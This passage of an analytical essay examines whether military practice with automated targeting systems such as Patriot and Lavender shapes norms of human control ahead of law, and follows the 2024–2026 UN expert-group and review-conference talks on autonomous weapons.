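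The army replied that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. The army was describing its rules, while Abraham's sources were describing what they did in practice. If both are accurate, officers had settled on a working standard well below the official one, as Huelss would expect. But if the army approved the shortcut, as the sources also say, commanders imposed much of that standard and it did not simply develop through routine.

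The account of the 20-second check is disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?*, from April 2026, calls the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and says that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders accepted. If this is right, the case is weaker evidence of analysts helplessly following a machine, but a numerical cut-off still helped determine who could be attacked, and commanders were responsible for choosing it.

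Abraham's sources said the army knew that Lavender was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. If that means nine in ten people on the list belonged there, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 who did not. An officer who accepts that rate without further checks has accepted a standard for how many mistaken targets are tolerable, even if no one states it.

How much people can check also depends on how many of them an army assigns to the work. An Israeli intelligence source said in 2023 that a human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. But a hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 names in about 23 days. Some cases would need far longer, and half an hour with poor intelligence might achieve little. Even so, quick checks may result from decisions about staff and deadlines as well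 as from the limits of the human mind. Those decisions are made under pressure, because people have to authorise targets rapidly when a system produces them rapidly, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

More recent work examines how this arrangement affects the law. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". On this view, the law formally remains in force and each target appears to have its own justification, but how sound that justification is depends on the system and the people who set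 its thresholds.

People can also blame a machine too quickly. On 28 February 2026, American forces struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. In much of the coverage, journalists asked whether the chatbot Claude was responsible. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting, and blames choices that people made over many years.

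## Do practices set norms before law does?

Huelss's wider argument reaches beyond Patriot and SKYNET, though he never sets it out step by step. It has four premises:

1. Established ways of operating weapons become standards for their appropriate use.
2. Technology shapes those ways of operating without political debate.
3. The standards then spread into ethical and legal norms.
4. Law is too slow or too vague to prevent this.

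If all four are true, the people who design and operate weapons decide how much human control over force is enough, and public oversight weakens. Huelss could not defend all of this in five pages, but the article is part of a longer body of work. He and Ingvild Bode, his colleague at Kent, developed the argument in an earlier article and a later book. Between the two, Bode looked for evidence with another researcher.

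### How the claim developed

In international relations, constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states do, mostly trace norms to public argument, such as the long debate behind the norms against nuclear weapons. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, objected that norms can also form while people develop, test and use a weapon. They distinguished fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works for an organisation. Huelss's 2019 article kept the concept of procedural norms and treated legal and ethical norms separately.

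The 2018 article explains more clearly than the 2019 one how a procedure could affect a more fundamental norm. Practice might change the content of an existing norm. For example, everyone may agree on "human control" while crews settle what the phrase means. Practice might also promote a new standard that people come to see as the right way to do things. Bode and Huelss warned that this could make it harder for states to agree on new binding rules.

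Bode and Watts provided the evidence later, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, then examined how people and machines had interacted in four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft. One was Patriot. The other three had shot down airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020.

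Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. This left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Armed forces made some tactical changes after things went wrong, but did not fundamentally reconsider whether they wanted so much automation. Bode and Watts concluded that decades of use had helped create an unspoken norm under which a reduced human role is acceptable.

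This is a much broader basis than a single Patriot battery. But a catalogue of features doesn't show what crews consider proper, and the four systems are in the study because they failed. In one of those failures, the crew that shot down the Iranian airliner misreported what its computer had correctly shown. That supports the finding that operators have a very hard job, but not the idea that they have learned to defer to the machine. The study is also not an independent test of Huelss's concept, because Bode had helped devise the concept and Huelss commented on a draft of the study.

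In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) distinguish a legal order, made up of rules, from a wider normative order that also includes regular practices and the ideas of appropriateness that go with them. They also note that states regulated or banned submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after their use in war, but banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational. In a 2023 article, Bode named the two sources of norms "practice-based" and "public-deliberative", which makes it easier to ask where they conflict.

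### Habit, error or norm?

A practice can be common without anyone approving of it, as with the skipped check that left office staff feeling guilty. Huelss assumes that approval follows from common practice. Bode and Watts infer approval largely from armed forces' failure to reconsider automation, but an army can have other reasons for keeping an automated weapon, as the Patriot case showed.

Hawley's finding that training reinforced crews' trust in Patriot is a better reply, since instructors don't usually teach recruits a habit they regard as a lapse. The premise is therefore plausible for American Patriot crews before 2003. Extending it to 28 systems in many countries would require similar evidence of what each armed force teaches and whom it praises or reprimands.

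### Deliberation behind closed doors

Much of what Huelss calls procedure results from deliberation. Officers draft rules of engagement, lawyers comment on them and a commander signs them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law.

Huelss can answer that he means open argument, and that little of this happens in public, since states do not have to publish their weapons reviews. A state also reviews a weapon early, when developing or acquiring it, but the way crews use the weapon can change over many years, as it did with Patriot's automatic mode.

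But this reply changes the claim, which is now that people do decide on these standards, though out of public view. The remedy would then be disclosure, and Bode and Watts recommend that states disclose how they operate such weapons.

### From procedure to law

Huelss writes that procedural norms can reshape legal ones, but he names no law that a procedural norm has changed. The best-known way for practice to become law is through customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. It forms only when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. If every army let computers choose targets because computers are faster, that would meet at most the first condition. Bode and Huelss acknowledge in their book that the practices they study remain far from "a general practice accepted as law".

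The same test can also count against stricter rules. In August 2026, Turkey told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that most of the obligations in its draft text had not become customary law, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Practice might still change how states read existing law. In the book's example, armed drones seem to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. Their governments defended it with new readings of legal standards, such as how imminent a threat must be before a state may use force in self-defence. Bode and Huelss think states agreed less about these standards by 2022 than they had ten years earlier. This is a good example of how technology can lead states to reinterpret law, but a poor example of a procedural norm, because governments had to argue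 for the new readings and others could contest them.

American policy is closer to what Huelss describes. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, like its 2023 replacement, requires senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review. The exemption closely fits how armed forces had already used weapons for decades. The directive is still a policy rather than a law, and officials chose its wording.

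### What states agreed in 2026

It is easier to judge now than in 2019 whether existing practice limits new law. Delegations once disagreed about whether they needed a definition, but they had a provisional one by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument".

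In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Sari points out that, read literally, this description could cover sensors and data-processing software that only might feed into such a weapon. On that reading, states would have to consider some of the data systems that Huelss thought the debate neglected, but it is unclear whether they intended this.

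Robert in den Bosch's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, lists the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points. In August 2026, China wanted to leave out weapons that had long existed and that international law already regulated. The draft excluded a system if the people planning or carrying out an attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood this clause as a way to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch and have also long existed.

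Here established practice influenced a draft of possible legal rules, much as Huelss would expect, but it did so through deliberation in a meeting that the UN broadcast. Brazil also challenged the clause because it might permit a loitering munition that searches for its assigned target for hours or days. Brazil proposed that operators should also have to determine the time and circumstances of the attack.

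Air defence did not get a comparable exemption. On the final day, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel themselves have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the description still applies. Patriot in automatic mode would therefore seem to fit the description.

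The description only sets the scope, as Pakistan's delegate told the expert group, and any prohibitions are set out elsewhere, so being covered by it does not make Patriot illegal. States could also exempt air defence later. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) left open the possibility of excluding certain types of systems, and Italy wanted to postpone that question to later negotiations. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, urged states not to narrow the description. So far, forty years of Patriot use have not exempted it from the rules under discussion.

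### How much control, and who decides?

One could object that new weapons don't need new law. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whether a person or a computer selects the target. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that existing law fully applied and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

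These rules specify what a crew may attack, but not how well the crew must understand the computer that identified the target. The old American requirement of "positive human control" did not specify this either, and it had little effect. The criticism that law is too vague is fair on this point.

The 2026 report calls for control and human judgement, and specifies some measures for exercising them. In den Bosch had shown in his 2025 briefing how hard it was to be precise. He asked whether an operator who takes a weapon out of its box has intervened, and answered, "Probably not." On the last day of the talks, Turkey put on record its view that the references to control and judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including those for self-protection, within limits a person has authorised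 beforehand.

Russia went further at the preparatory meeting and said that states should decide for themselves which forms of control to use. If they do, the armed forces will largely determine in practice what control means, as Huelss predicted. But governments will have deliberately left that decision to them, which is different from a procedure replacing a political decision without anyone noticing.

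Other governments had wanted more. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations.

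### The review conference

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that supported negotiations based on the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a majority of its 128 parties. About 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 nevertheless failed to start treaty negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". States dropped both terms and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold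 criticises the outcome, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Twelve years of talks have produced no binding rule, which supports Huelss's view that law is slow. The talks give much weaker support to his explanation that military routine crowds out public debate. That did not happen here, since the expert group held thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, as well as many informal consultations. A small minority of states then used the convention's consensus rule to block what most states wanted. States banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, so the convention can act before a weapon is in general use if the major military powers agree.

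Huelss might reply that practice explains the resistance, since states that have invested in such weapons are reluctant to restrict them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw major advantages in autonomous weapons. But a government can block a treaty to keep a military advantage without believing that the way its soldiers use the weapon is appropriate. Showing that a procedural norm played a part would require evidence that officials cited existing practice as the proper standard. China's argument about long-existing weapons comes close to this, but Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" does not.

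States that want a treaty can still pursue one elsewhere, as Løvold expects them to. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state has a veto. It has already hosted informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where in den Bosch gave his 2025 briefing. A treaty that began in the Assembly could move faster, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.
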